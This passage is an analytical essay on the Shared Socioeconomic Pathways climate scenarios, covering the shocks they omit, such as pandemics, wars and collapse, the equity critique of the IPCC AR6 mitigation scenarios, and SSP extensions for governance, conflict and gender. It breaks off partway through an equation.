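COVID-19 arrived while some of the same researchers were evaluating the SSPs. In a box on the pandemic in the 2020 evaluation, O’Neill and colleagues call shocks irregular but expected, and describe them as "implicit possibilities" within the narratives. They consider three ways the pandemic could turn out:

- The economy recovers quickly, in a V shape. Carbon dioxide emissions fall by 4 to 7% in 2020, with little long-term effect on temperature.
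- The effects last. Growth stays lower (an L-shaped recovery) and inequality and conflict increase, which moves the world towards SSP4. Or governments invest in health and education and people travel less, which moves it towards SSP1.
- The pandemic helps push society past a tipping point and onto a fundamentally new course.

Only the third outcome might require a change to the SSPs, and O'Neill and colleagues doubt even that, because the new course could still fall within the range of challenges that the five pathways cover. By this reasoning, hardly any shock could show that the set needs to change. They are probably right about the range, but a researcher studying what happens when a flood strikes during a pandemic needs a pathway that includes a pandemic. Elsewhere in the evaluation, O'Neill and colleagues accept that the SSPs may under-represent futures driven by disruptive events, such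 as violent conflict or unexpectedly rapid progress in artificial intelligence.

### What the nearest pathways contain

SSP3 is the pathway that comes closest to describing a pandemic. The tables that accompany its narrative list low investment in health, poor access to clinics and clean water, and high mortality. Its weak global institutions would presumably struggle to share vaccines. SSP4 has similar problems in its poorest countries. But neither pathway includes an outbreak. Mortality is steadily high, with no year in which deaths suddenly jump or schools and borders close.

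Even the pathways that look safest have risks. SSP5 has excellent health care, but also a lot of tourism and migration, which would help a new virus spread. Nobody can tell from the narrative which effect would be stronger.

O'Neill and colleagues offer a British exercise as evidence that the SSPs can handle such questions. In May 2020, people from research, government and business wrote versions of the pathways for the United Kingdom, with health investment and the response to global shocks among the main elements. This is weak evidence, since the participants were already living through a pandemic. The SSPs fail a better test, because nothing in the five narratives would have prompted someone using them in 2018 to think about a pandemic.

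The pathways come closer to including a war between major powers. The 2015 paper suggests that SSP3 might come about if a regional dispute over territory grew into a larger conflict between major countries and set the blocs against each other. It cites the reversal of globalisation on the eve of the First World War as a precedent. Economic trouble in large countries is another possible cause, and the narrative doesn't depend on either. The figures show no sign of such a war, as world population and average income in SSP3 keep growing until 2100. A war on the scale of 1914 or 1939 would kill tens of millions of people and destroy cities and ports, and a nuclear war could be far worse.

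Institutional collapse is missing too, and SSP3 seems to describe its opposite. National governments are dominant in SSP3, and the authoritarian ones need working ministries and police to run their highly regulated economies. Neither SSP3 nor SSP4 has a country whose government stops functioning, as Somalia's did in 1991. International bodies also survive, though they coordinate unevenly for the rest of the century.

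### The older scenarios that included collapse

Earlier scenario writers did consider collapse. The Global Scenario Group, an international team of natural and social scientists formed in 1995, sorted possible futures into three families. In "Conventional Worlds", society develops gradually. In "Great Transitions", its values and institutions change for the better. In "Barbarization", the stresses of a conventional world overwhelm the markets and institutions meant to manage them.

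The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Branch Points*, the group's 1997 report, tells this story as a chain of causes. Rich countries cut development aid, inequality grows, and resentment and migration grow with it. Small wars spread, investors leave the troubled regions, and governments spend on security what they used to spend on roads and the environment. Civil order fails in many places. What happens next depends on the institutions that still have power:

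- In "Breakdown" they can't contain the disorder. Trade and finance collapse, industry shrinks, technology regresses and the population eventually falls. Equality increases, but only because everybody gets poorer.
- In "Fortress World" they form alliances to protect the rich. Elites withdraw into guarded enclaves and put minerals and fresh water under military control, while most people live in poverty outside.

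SSP4 resembles a milder Fortress World that has an elite but no soldiers. Breakdown has no counterpart among the SSPs. Even the group's scenarios lack a great-power war. The group expected many small conflicts "rather than big wars" and thought the risk of total war was declining, a common view a few years after the Cold War.

The IPCC considered Barbarization for its 2000 scenarios and rejected it. A box in the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* lists about a dozen catastrophic futures from the literature, including this one. It explains that the report leaves them out because, although emissions might be low in a collapsing economy, people would have more urgent problems and give emissions little attention. The IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines*, from the same report, adds that the writing team excluded "disaster" scenarios that are hard to quantify with formal models, and wanted no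 more than four storylines. The worlds in all four storylines are generally richer than the world of 2000.

The argument about emissions made sense for scenarios meant mainly to cover a range of emissions, but it doesn't apply to the SSPs, because half of their design concerns adaptation. A country in Breakdown emits little but has almost no means of coping with a drought, so it would belong beyond SSP3 on the adaptation axis.

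The SSP developers knew the Global Scenario Group's work and mention its Great Transition as a model for a version of SSP1 with much lower consumption. To check for gaps in their coverage, they plotted the five pathways against economic growth and sustainability, and found two. But their growth scale ran from low to high, so they did not look for a missing pathway in which the world economy shrinks.

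Other researchers asked for more disruption while the SSPs were taking shape. Rothman and colleagues quote Lane and Montgomery (2014), in *An institutional critique of new climate scenarios*, who complained that the first storylines "all run on like clockwork" to the end of the century. These requests, Rothman and colleagues write, "went largely unheeded". They give four reasons, drawn from their own experience in the field:

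- Many scenario writers believe that change is gradual, or that surprises average out.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate.
- Governments take part in many assessments and prefer futures they find acceptable.
- Models calibrated to the past can't easily represent a break with it.

Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, had already blamed political pressure and the models for the omission. Rob Swart was well placed to judge because he had co-written the Barbarization scenarios and then co-edited the 2000 IPCC report that excluded them. For the SSPs, though, political pressure is the weaker explanation. Governments had to approve the summary of the 2000 report, while the SSP process was less formal. Rothman and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that participants carried over their caution from the earlier process, which is plausible but hard to verify. The models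 are a more convincing explanation. The catch-up equations behind the GDP projections have no term for a bad year, so a narrative that included a collapse would have had no matching figures.

### Do shocks wash out over eighty years?

The designers can reasonably argue that even large shocks may hardly show over a century. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the break-up of the Soviet Union, one of the largest political events of the last century, had only a passing effect on world economic growth.

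Whether a shock's effect fades over time depends on the kind of loss it causes. The table's example is a country whose income of $10,000 per person would normally grow by 2% a year.

| What happens | Income after 10 years | Income after 80 years | Shortfall after 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | $12,190 | $48,750 | none |
| 10% lost at the start, recovered within five years | $12,190 | $48,750 | none |
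| 10% lost at the start and never recovered, with growth back at 2% | $10,970 | $43,880 | 10% |
| The same unrecovered loss at the start and every 20 years after that, four times in all | $10,970 | $31,990 | 34% |
| No sudden loss, but growth falls to 1.5% for good | $11,610 | $32,910 | 33% |

The defence holds completely for the V-shaped recovery but fails for a permanent slowdown, which eventually costs a third of income even though growth falls by only half a percentage point. The slowdown is easy to underestimate at first. After ten years it has reduced income by about 5%, half as much as the sudden loss, and it takes about 21 years before its effect exceeds that loss.

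The SSPs can represent a slowdown reasonably well, since slow growth distinguishes SSP3 from SSP1. A researcher who expected an L-shaped recovery could move to a pathway with lower growth, as the COVID-19 box suggests. The repeated losses in the fourth row are harder to represent. Each looks small enough to ignore over eighty years, but they add up to as much damage as the slowdown.

History partly supports the defence. West Germany and Japan had regained their pre-war incomes by the mid-1950s, a fast recovery of the kind the Solow model predicts when a country has lost much of its capital. But the war's political effects lasted longer, leaving Europe divided for more than forty years. An event with no lasting effect on GDP can still determine which countries cooperate, and international cooperation is one of the main differences between SSP1 and SSP3.

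World averages also hide economic collapses in individual countries. The Soviet collapse barely affected global growth, but Russia's output fell by about 40% in the 1990s and took more than fifteen years to return to its 1990 level. The later recovery could not help people who faced a heatwave during those years. Researchers studying adaptation in one country therefore usually need to account for such periods, even though they can be ignored when estimating global emissions in 2100.

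Nobody can say when a shock will come, which is another part of the defence. But simulations of civil war don't need to predict any particular war. They need only the rate at which wars begin, and enough past wars to estimate it. There have been too few wars between major powers to do this, so any rate would be close to a guess. Unpredictable timing is therefore a good reason to leave a great-power war out of the standard figures, but a much weaker reason to leave out the income crises that some countries have every decade.

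Finally, each added shock multiplies the number of scenarios. If a pandemic, a major war and a collapse of international institutions can each either happen or not, the five pathways become 40 scenarios. If each shock can also come early, in the middle or late in the century, there are 320, even before combining them with different amounts of warming. No modelling team could run all of these, so each would pick its own favourites and the teams would no longer share a common set.

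But this is only an argument against including every combination. Rothman and colleagues describe several studies that tested existing scenarios with "wild cards", meaning unlikely events with large effects. One from 2012, eight years before COVID-19, included a pandemic. A later Dutch study linked the SSPs to wild cards that included a global pandemic and the collapse of the internet.

### Has the world followed SSP3?

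In June 2025 Keywan Riahi, who coordinated the development of the SSPs, said that the world had developed largely in line with SSP3 in recent years. *Scientists long ago envisioned the end of climate cooperation* (MacNamara, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, quotes him describing "a much more fragmented world" in which countries find it harder to collaborate and economic prospects are worse. By then the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and cut most of its development aid.

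Riahi added that the match is imperfect. Population projections are now well below those of SSP3, and clean technology has been much more successful. The mismatch in emissions is large. *Constructing Climate Catastrophism*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calculates that in SSP3-7.0, a high-emissions version of the pathway, the world burns about 230% more coal in 2100 than in 2023. Riahi thinks clean energy is now cheap enough to prevent the old worst-case emissions even if climate policy collapsed everywhere. The world today therefore resembles SSP3's narrative much more than its numbers.

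Other scenario writers have read the same period differently. In *What climate scenario are we living in?*, written two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kemp-Benedict (2022), who had worked on SSP3, saw worrying signs of it but thought the world was arguably just as much in SSP5. Later that year, in *Trending Troubles*, Gallopín (2022) used the Global Scenario Group's set and concluded that the world was stuck in "Market Forces", the group's version of business as usual. Raskin and Swart had found elements of all their scenarios at once. Matching a scenario to these years is not a demanding test, because informed people have matched them to such different ones.

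The designers still deserve some credit for taking seriously, when they drafted SSP3 in 2011, the possibility that decades of growing trade and international cooperation would reverse. But the IPCC's 2000 scenarios already included a similar divided, slow-growing world, and a set that covers both cooperation and rivalry, and both fast and slow growth, will nearly always include one that resembles the present. The designers never claimed that SSP3 was more likely than the other four, so its resemblance to the early 2020s doesn't confirm a forecast. The resemblance is also weak evidence about 2100, because ten or fifteen years of rivalry could end as quickly as they began.

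The narrative also said little about how the change would come. In SSP3, policies shift "over time" towards security, but a pandemic closed borders within weeks, an invasion disrupted Europe's energy trade within months, and one election reversed American policy on climate and aid. If Kemp-Benedict was right about 2022 and Riahi about 2025, the world moved in three years from a mixture of SSP3 and SSP5 to something closer to SSP3 alone. None of the five pathways includes a shift like that.

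## Do the climate scenarios keep the Global South poor?

Buhaug and Vestby objected that poor countries grow implausibly fast in the SSPs. A group of researchers in India makes a seemingly opposite complaint about the AR6 emissions scenarios, which rely heavily on the SSPs. They say these scenarios meet climate targets by keeping poor countries poor. Both complaints have some basis. In the strictest of these scenarios, average income in sub-Saharan Africa triples between 2020 and 2050, much faster growth than the region has had since 1970, but it is still only an eighth of North America's at the end of that period.

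### What 556 scenarios project for 2050

*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) analysed 556 of the 700 AR6 scenarios that limit warming to between 1.5°C and 2°C. These 556 all report results for ten world regions, so researchers can compare rich regions with poor ones. Twenty-one IAMs produced them, but REMIND and MESSAGE account for 49%. The researchers averaged each model's results for 2050, then averaged across models. They found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050 in these scenarios.

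Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, give incomes for the strictest group of scenarios, the 69 that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. By 2050, income per person rises from about $3,000 to $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and from $55,000 to $72,000 in North America, in 2010 dollars adjusted for price differences. Sub-Saharan income in 2050 is still below the 2020 world average of $14,000. Kanitkar and Jayaraman write that the scenarios "perpetuate or aggravate" today's inequalities. The difference in dollars does get worse, growing from $52,000 to $63,000, but the ratio of North American to sub-Saharan income falls from about 18 to 8.

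An earlier version of the assessment, which Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023) published under the same title with the advocacy organisation Third World Network, has more detail on energy and carbon. In the scenarios, North Americans in 2050 use six to eight times as much energy per person as sub-Saharan Africans and about five times as much as South Asians. These figures include all energy sources, so solar and wind power do not make up for the missing coal in poor regions.

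The gap in consumption looks even wider. In a short summary of the same work, Jayaraman and colleagues (2023) put yearly consumption of goods and services in 2050 at $3,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa and $5,000 in South Asia, against $40,000 in Western Europe and $59,000 in North America. This gap probably looks wider partly because the income figures adjust for lower prices in poor countries and the consumption figures apparently don't.

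North America and the rich Pacific countries also burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than any other region, while coal use falls to zero in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. A looser climate target mainly helps rich regions, which burn more fossil fuel per person in the 2°C scenarios than in the 1.5°C ones. There is little change for the regions that use the least energy.

All these scenarios rely on removing or capturing carbon dioxide. In the strictest group, power plants and other facilities capture and store 171 to 474 billion tonnes before the world reaches net zero, and forests and other land take up another 9 to 163 billion. Developing countries account for 65 to 85% of the total. That share is not large relative to their population, which is more than four-fifths of the world's. It is harder to defend if removal should reflect responsibility for past emissions, or if the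 trees and energy crops displace food production. Kanitkar and Jayaraman cite research in which more people are at risk of hunger in the stricter scenarios.

The emissions cuts for this decade are the most lopsided result. According to African Arguments' *Modelling injustice*, a news report on the assessment, Africa has to cut its emissions by 80% by 2030, and North America and Europe by 50 to 55%. The assessment's regional figures for this decade come only from the REMIND and MESSAGE models, so other models might divide the cuts differently. Sub-Saharan Africa also emits so little per person that an 80% cut there saves few tonnes. But it is hard to see how a region could build up industry and an electricity supply while cutting its emissions that much.

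Kanitkar and Jayaraman criticise the IPCC for reporting medians from a collection of scenarios that is not a statistical sample. Their own averages have the same weakness, since they depend on which teams submitted scenarios. An average for sub-Saharan Africa also combines South Africa with Burundi, so readers can learn little about either country from it.

### Growing too fast and staying too poor

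Buhaug and Vestby asked whether the growth rates were believable, and Kanitkar and colleagues whether the resulting income levels were fair. A projection can have implausible growth rates and also lead to unfair income levels.

Suppose a rich country has ten times the income of a poor one and grows by 1.5% a year. The table shows the gap after 26 years, the time from the assessment's publication to 2050.

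| Yearly growth in the poor country | Rich country's income as a multiple of the poor country's |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.3 |
| 1.5% | 10 |
| 3.2% | 6.5 |
| 10.9% | 1 |

The third row is $10 \times (1.015/1.032)^{26} \approx 6.5$. It uses the 3.2% growth rate that the OECD team projected for the twelve poorest countries in SSP3, while the first row uses the 0.1% those countries had achieved since 1970. A projection can be very optimistic by historical standards and still leave a gap that many people would call unjust. At 3.2% against 1.5%, the gap would take almost 140 years to close.

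The two groups of critics would correct the scenarios in opposite directions. Lower growth in poor countries would make the projections more believable, but it would also make the world of 2050 more unequal. The higher growth needed for a fairer world is harder to believe. For sub-Saharan Africa just to reach the projected world average of $27,000 by 2050, its average income would have to grow by 7.6% a year for thirty years. China managed that after 1980, but hardly any other country has.

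The right correction depends on how people use the scenario. A researcher estimating flood deaths in Niger needs an income that Niger might plausibly have. Governments negotiating who should cut emissions are choosing among futures, and a poor country has good reason to reject one in which it stays poor. The IPCC describes the AR6 scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts, and warns that most make no explicit assumptions about global equity. But Kanitkar and Jayaraman point out that the Sharm el-Sheikh plan says limiting warming "requires" the median 43% cut in emissions by 2030. When governments treat a scenario result as a requirement, the incomes assumed in the scenarios become a question of justice.

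The assessment also stops in 2050. In the OECD version of SSP2, national incomes keep converging and are fairly close by 2100, so Kanitkar and Jayaraman exaggerate when they write of "perpetual" inequality.

### Which results come from the SSPs and which from the models

The income gap comes mostly from the SSPs, because IAM teams generally take GDP from them as an input. The assessment's own scenarios are good evidence for this, since average incomes in 2050 are almost identical under the 1.5°C and 2°C targets. If emissions cuts were keeping Africa poor in the models, the stricter target should leave it noticeably poorer. The IAMs do, however, determine where emissions are cut.

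| Result | Layer that mostly produces it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | SSP | The GDP teams' growth models project it |
| Consumption | SSP, then IAM | It follows income, after the IAM has set aside money for investment |
| Total energy use | Both | The IAM calculates energy demand, which depends strongly on SSP income |
| Fossil fuel use by region | IAM | The model gives up fossil fuels first where that costs least |
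| Carbon removal by region | IAM | The model removes carbon where land and storage are cheap |
| Cuts by 2030 | IAM | The model cuts first where that costs least |

### Cutting emissions where it is cheapest

Many IAMs look for the cheapest way for the whole world to reach a climate target. If region *i* cuts its emissions by $a_i$ tonnes at a cost of $C_i$, and the world needs a total cut of *A*, the problem is

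$$\min \sum_i C_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i = A$$

In the solution, the marginal cost of cutting emissions is the same everywhere, $C_i'(a_i) = p$, where *p* is a single world carbon price. If cutting the last tonne cost $100 in Germany and $40 in India, moving that cut to India would save $60, so the model would move it. The calculation does not depend on which countries are richer or which caused the problem.

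Suppose a poor region and a rich region must together cut emissions by 90 tonnes. Both can make some cuts that cost almost nothing. After those, each further tonne costs $1 more than the last in the poor region and $2 more in the rich one.

| Division of the work | Poor region cuts | Rich region cuts | Poor region pays | Rich region pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 60 tonnes | 30 tonnes | $1,800 | $900 | $2,700 |
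| Equal cuts | 45 tonnes | 45 tonnes | $1,013 | $2,025 | $3,038 |
| Lowest total cost, rich region pays | 60 tonnes | 30 tonnes | $0 | $2,700 | $2,700 |

When total cost is minimised, the poor region makes two-thirds of the emissions cuts and bears two-thirds of the cost. Equal cuts would cost 12.5% more in total. Economists often defend cost minimisation anyway because, as the last row shows, the region that cuts emissions need not be the one that pays. But a typical scenario includes no payments from rich to poor regions, so a reader sees only where the cuts take place. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* that studies which calculate these payments afterwards produce estimates ranging from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions. Rich countries would resist paying that much.

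Cutting emissions is often cheaper in poor countries because land and labour cost less, and because building a solar plant where there is no power station costs less than replacing a power station that still works. But the models may overstate these savings. Pachauri and colleagues note that the models typically leave out the high cost of borrowing in poor countries. That cost can make a solar farm in Zambia expensive to finance even if it is cheap to build.

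The criticism doesn't apply to every scenario. According to the IPCC, about half of the scenarios in AR6 assume that emissions are cut wherever in the world it costs least, and the rest cover existing policies or action that differs between regions and sectors.

### Giving richer regions more weight

Some IAMs maximise human welfare instead of minimising cost, and these have a different problem. A common formula for world welfare is

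$$W = \sum_i w_i L_i \ln c_i$$

Here $L_i$ is a region's population, $c_i$ is consumption per person and $w_i$ is the weight that the modellers give the region. The logarithm makes an extra dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. With equal weights, an extra dollar counts 18 times as much for someone who consumes $3,000 a year as for someone who consumes $55,000. A model with equal weights will therefore move money from rich regions to poor ones until everyone consumes the same amount.

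Most modellers didn't want that result. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the method they use to prevent it, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They first run the model without trade or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in inverse proportion to the value of an extra dollar there, and run the model again. With the logarithmic formula, the weight is proportional to consumption, so the person with $55,000 now counts 18 times as much as the person with $3,000. An extra dollar is then worth the same in both regions, so redistribution no longer raises total welfare in the model.

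One modelling team that Stanton quotes acknowledged that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". This is a reasonable worry for someone who wants to study carbon taxes, because no government is about to equalise world incomes. But the modellers are selective in applying the principle that a dollar is worth less to richer people. In the standard formula for the discount rate, $r = \rho + \eta g$, the second term reduces the value of a future dollar because people will be richer by then, yet the same models don't treat a dollar as worth less to Norwegians than to Nigeriens.

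Kanitkar and Jayaraman make too broad a claim when they write that these weights freeze income inequality at existing levels in most versions of the models. Stanton specifies that only models which maximise welfare across several regions use the weights, while those that minimise cost or simulate markets do not need them. Even in models that use them, the weights prevent transfers of money between regions but not faster growth in poor regions. In the critics' own figures, North America's lead over Africa falls from 18-fold to 8-fold, so the scenarios do not freeze relative incomes.

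The weights can still influence the recommended climate policy, because they make a given loss of income count equally in Niger and in Norway. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares carbon prices under different regional weights in RICE, a well-known welfare-maximising model, and notes that few studies have measured the weights' effect, while many have examined discount rates.

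### What Southern researchers want instead

African experts discussed the issue on 20–22 March 2024 at a meeting hosted by the African Group of Negotiators Experts Support (AGNES), a think tank that helps African countries prepare a common position for climate negotiations. African Arguments reported that, at the end of the meeting, participants asked modellers for models in which energy use per person and living standards converge between the Global South and the Global North. They also wanted future IPCC reports to take better account of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in the UN climate convention that rich countries, which have polluted most, should do more.

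Youba Sokona, a former vice-chair of the IPCC, told African Arguments that a new modelling framework should explicitly include historical responsibility, and that current models minimise short-term costs and give too little weight to development. Yamina Saheb, a lead author of AR6, called the scenarios "neo-colonialist" because they do not aim for convergence in housing, mobility and good food. India also raised the issue at IPCC sessions in 2022, as did the African Group at the 2023 climate summit.

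Emissions figures support the claim about responsibility. The countries that the UN convention lists as developed emitted 44% of the world's carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2019, excluding land use, but had less than a fifth of its people. Jayaraman and colleagues compare each region's share of the world's population with its share of the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit within a given warming limit. They find that the scenarios also give rich regions more than their share of what is left, and they advise developing countries not to use the scenarios as a benchmark in negotiations. *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, a poster by Jayaraman and Kanitkar, made the same case to the global stocktake, the UN's review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

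Kanitkar and Jayaraman want the IPCC's next report to include scenarios built without an integrated assessment model. For AR6, the IPCC accepted only scenarios that came from a formal model and ran to 2100. A study that divided the carbon budget fairly between countries but ended in 2050 was therefore ineligible, however good it was.

These requests concern different parts of the scenario process. Making incomes converge faster would require new GDP projections for the SSPs. A carbon budget that reflects past emissions would require new constraints in the IAMs but no change to the SSPs. The IPCC sets the rules of admission.

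### Rich countries that stop growing

The gap could also narrow if rich countries stayed roughly as rich as they are while poor ones caught up. None of the five SSPs describes this. The slowest growth for rich countries in the IIASA and PIK projections is 0.6% a year, in PIK's SSP3, and even that makes them about 70% richer by 2100.

O'Neill and colleagues mentioned a low-growth version of SSP1 in 2015 but did not develop it. Pachauri and colleagues now write that assumptions such as continuous GDP growth "often go unchallenged". Their essay has some authority here because two of its co-authors, Bas van Ruijven and Keywan Riahi, helped to develop the SSPs.

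Zero growth in rich countries would reduce inequality less than its supporters may hope. If North American income stayed at $55,000 until 2050, it would be about six times that of sub-Saharan Africa instead of eight times. African incomes already triple in the scenarios, which narrows the ratio far more. The effect on emissions could be larger, because North American income in 2050 would be about a quarter lower than projected, and energy use in these models closely follows income. Lower emissions there would leave more of the carbon budget for others. But modellers could not simply hold one region's income constant, because a stagnant North America would also import less from poor countries.

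AR6 did include some related scenarios. Pachauri and colleagues point to the Low Energy Demand scenario and the Sustainable Development Pathway, which the IPCC chose as illustrative examples. Both include changes in how people live and how much energy they need, so they cover some of what was missing.

### The modellers' replies

Pachauri and colleagues, most of whom work with IAMs, concede much of the criticism. They accept that minimising cost puts emissions cuts in regions with little money and weak institutions, and that this could hold back development there. They also write that working in well-resourced institutions, mostly in the Global North, gives them blind spots. When IIASA announced the essay, Pachauri added that current scenarios in some respects "already go further than some critiques suggest".

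Income is one of those respects. The essay reports that inequality between countries falls about twice as fast in SSP2 as it has in recent years. This answers the criticism that the scenarios hold inequality fixed, but it also supports Buhaug and Vestby's complaint. It does not answer Kanitkar and colleagues' main objection, which is about the incomes people would have in 2050.

The essay places much of the blame for uneven cuts on the scenario framework. The SSPs do not specify how countries share the effort, so the models minimise cost by default. There is good evidence that the models can follow other rules when modellers prescribe them. Modellers ran more scenarios with different obligations for different countries under the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only developed countries to cut emissions, than after the Paris Agreement let every country set its own target. Overall, teams have mostly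 left such obligations out of their scenarios.

Pachauri and colleagues want future scenarios to give each region a carbon budget based on a stated principle of fairness, and to track payments between regions. They also recommend guaranteeing everyone a decent standard of living, but warn that a model that does this and still minimises cost may put most of the burden on people just above that standard, while the rich carry on consuming.

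Policymakers can also use the existing scenarios more carefully. The EU's scientific advisers on climate change judged scenarios by international fairness as well as feasibility when they recommended a target for 2040. They chose an emissions cut of 90 to 95% from 1990 levels, stricter than the median scenario, and also called for support to other countries. The same database that produced the contested 43% figure can therefore support a more demanding target for a rich region.

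A second group of modellers, Nikas, Sampedro and colleagues (2026), is more doubtful about the tools. In *The challenge with climate-energy-economy models in constructing fair and equitable climate futures*, they observe that few of the thousands of published scenarios explicitly consider fairness between countries. The models lump very different Southern countries together and omit much of what affects poor countries' ability to raise money, including credit risk and access to loans. Modellers usually calculate the cheapest emissions cuts first and check the effects on poverty or hunger afterwards. Nikas and colleagues instead propose "development first" scenarios, in which a model has to meet development goals as well as the climate target.

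### Scenarios with equity built in

Some researchers have built such scenarios. Kanitkar and Jayaraman describe one set that sorts 179 countries into five groups by 15 indicators of income, health, education, infrastructure, energy and emissions. By 2050, energy use in every country converges on 75 gigajoules per person, close to today's world average, and each country gets a fair share of the remaining carbon budget. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.7°C, Germany would need to reach net zero by 2039, six years before its official target. India would have until between 2053 and 2100, depending on the temperature limit.

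In a related exercise, they rearranged the median 1.5°C scenario so that rich countries cut emissions faster and poor ones have more time. Total emissions from 2020 to 2050 stay almost the same, at about 487 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 486 billion. To make up for the slower start in poor countries, yearly emissions in 2050 have to fall to 1.2 billion tonnes instead of 3.3 billion. The exercise shows that the 1.5°C budget can be met with a different division of emissions between rich and poor countries than the one in the AR6 scenarios. It does not show what the faster cuts would cost or whether any rich country would agree to them.

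The Global Justice Project's *Global Justice Scenarios* combine three income distributions with three speeds of fossil fuel phase-out. The table gives the warming in 2100.

| Yearly income per person in 2100 | Fast phase-out | Current pledges | Current policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about €28,000 in the poorest regions to over €200,000 in the richest | 2.6°C | 4.1°C | 4.8°C |
| €120,000 in every country | 2.6°C | 4.2°C | 4.9°C |
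| €60,000 in every country, with shorter working hours and changed diets | 1.8°C | 2.7°C | 3.3°C |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so equality alone has little effect on the climate in this model. Warming is lower in the third row because people consume less. They work about 1,000 hours a year, spend less of their income on material goods and eat differently, which frees land. An income of €60,000 is comparable to that of the richest countries today, so the third row describes a future missing from the SSPs, in which the richest countries hardly grow and the poorest grow a great deal.

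The absolute temperatures look high, since most estimates put warming under current policies at around 3°C. The differences between the rows are probably more reliable. The scenario in the third row also requires every poor country to reach the present income of the richest countries by 2100, which is more convergence than in most SSP projections.

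## Can the missing matters be added without losing a common standard?

Critics want the SSPs to include failing institutions, wars, pandemics and rich countries that stop growing. Each addition would make the set more complete but harder to use as a common standard. The designers' best defence is that they deliberately kept the pathways basic so that thousands of studies could use them and add their own detail. That approach works well for many subjects, but badly for anything that ought to change the population or GDP figures themselves, because more than half of SSP studies use those figures.

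### Thin on purpose

According to O'Neill and colleagues, the designers gave numbers only to variables that emissions and impact models commonly take as inputs and that affect one another. They encouraged other researchers to write extensions for everything else.

Users of a thin standard have to accept fewer disputed claims. A hydrologist who wants to know how many people will live on a flood plain in 2070 needs a population figure. If the standard also fixed the year in which each country became a dictatorship, the hydrologist would have to accept a particular theory of politics or stop using the standard. Mistakes in an extension also do less damage. If the governance projections are too optimistic, as they seem to be for SSP3, another team can replace them without anyone recalculating flood exposure.

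The SSPs are now widely used. Andrijevic, Zimm and colleagues report in *Representing gender inequality in scenarios improves understanding of climate challenges* that databases of the SSP literature held about 2,500 papers from 2014 to 2021. O'Neill and colleagues found 715 studies up to 2019 that combined an SSP with a level of forcing, which was the main purpose of the framework. Other researchers have extended the pathways to oceans, forests and air pollution, which the twelve people who wrote the narratives could hardly have covered in detail.

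But choosing variables that models already use favours subjects modellers have already studied. IAMs had no input for the quality of government, so there was little demand for projections of it, and without projections modellers had little reason to add the input.

### Extensions for governance, conflict and gender

An extension usually quantifies something that the narratives describe in words. IIASA's *New SSP Extensions Explorer launched in open access* reports that in February 2024 IIASA and the committee that coordinates the SSPs put more than a dozen extensions on one website. The site, which Andrijevic helped to develop, includes projections of poverty, migration, income inequality and the rule of law. Xexakis and colleagues list 20 variables from extensions, compared with five main SSP variables.

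| Subject | In the basic SSPs | In extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Words only | An overall score, government effectiveness, control of corruption, the rule of law |
| Conflict | Words only | The probability of armed conflict, and GDP lowered to allow for it |
| Gender | Equality rated high, medium or low, plus years of schooling for each sex | An index of gender inequality |

Gender is a useful test of the defence because it is already partly in the core. Women's schooling influences both the population and the GDP projections, although the GDP projections don't fully allow for more women taking paid work. The narratives also don't explain what "high" or "low" equality means. A government that bars girls from school, as Afghanistan's has done, would change the population, the economy and the country's ability to adapt. An index calculated afterwards can't be used to update the core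 figures for those changes.

Extensions can also become inconsistent with the core pathways when the core is updated. The studies behind the website date from 2015 to 2023, but the SSP teams replaced the population and GDP figures in early 2024. A researcher who combines the new GDP figures with an extension that has not been recalculated is mixing two versions of the same pathway. The website's regional averages still use the 2013 population and GDP figures, according to IIASA's *About* page.

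### How often do studies use them?

Critics reply that an extension has no effect on studies that ignore it, and Leininger and colleagues note that most global scenarios still have no numbers for politics. Andrijevic, Schleussner and colleagues make a similar complaint about adaptation in *Towards scenario representation of adaptive capacity for global climate change assessments* (2023). Global models seldom represent adaptation in detail, and those that do rarely account for how much better some societies can adapt than others.

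There doesn't seem to be a direct count of how many studies use the governance or conflict extensions, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. Only about 1% of the 2,500 papers, or roughly 25, explicitly examined gender. This is a count of topics, though, and most of these papers could not have used the gender index because it came out only in 2020. Pedde and colleagues cite a finding that adaptation studies made up 3% of the literature on SSP extensions by 2023. Adaptation researchers are the most likely to need a governance score, so the potential audience within that literature is small.

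Regional extensions have done better. Of the roughly 100 quantitative studies in the largest group that Pedde and colleagues reviewed, 18 built on regional narratives. Studies of land use and farming, for instance, started from the European version of the SSPs. So researchers do reuse extensions, at least when these provide ready-made regional stories.

O'Neill and colleagues counted the uses of each element separately, so their published figures do not establish the stronger claim that most studies use only population and GDP.

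Moving politics into the core may not be enough to make researchers use it. Education is one of the quantified drivers, yet in the same counts only about 4% of studies used it directly. It still influences far more than 4% of studies, because the population and GDP figures depend on it. A governance figure would have the same indirect influence only if the GDP teams used it too.

### Four ways to repair the set

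Suppose G is the quality of a country's government, Y its income and C the state of the climate. In the governance extension, G depends on income (and on schooling, which is left out here for simplicity):

$$G_t = f(Y_t)$$

Income affects government, but bad government never reduces income. If governance became a quantified driver, the scenario writers would choose a path for G to suit each narrative, and the GDP teams would use it:

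$$Y_{t+1} = h(Y_t, G_t)$$

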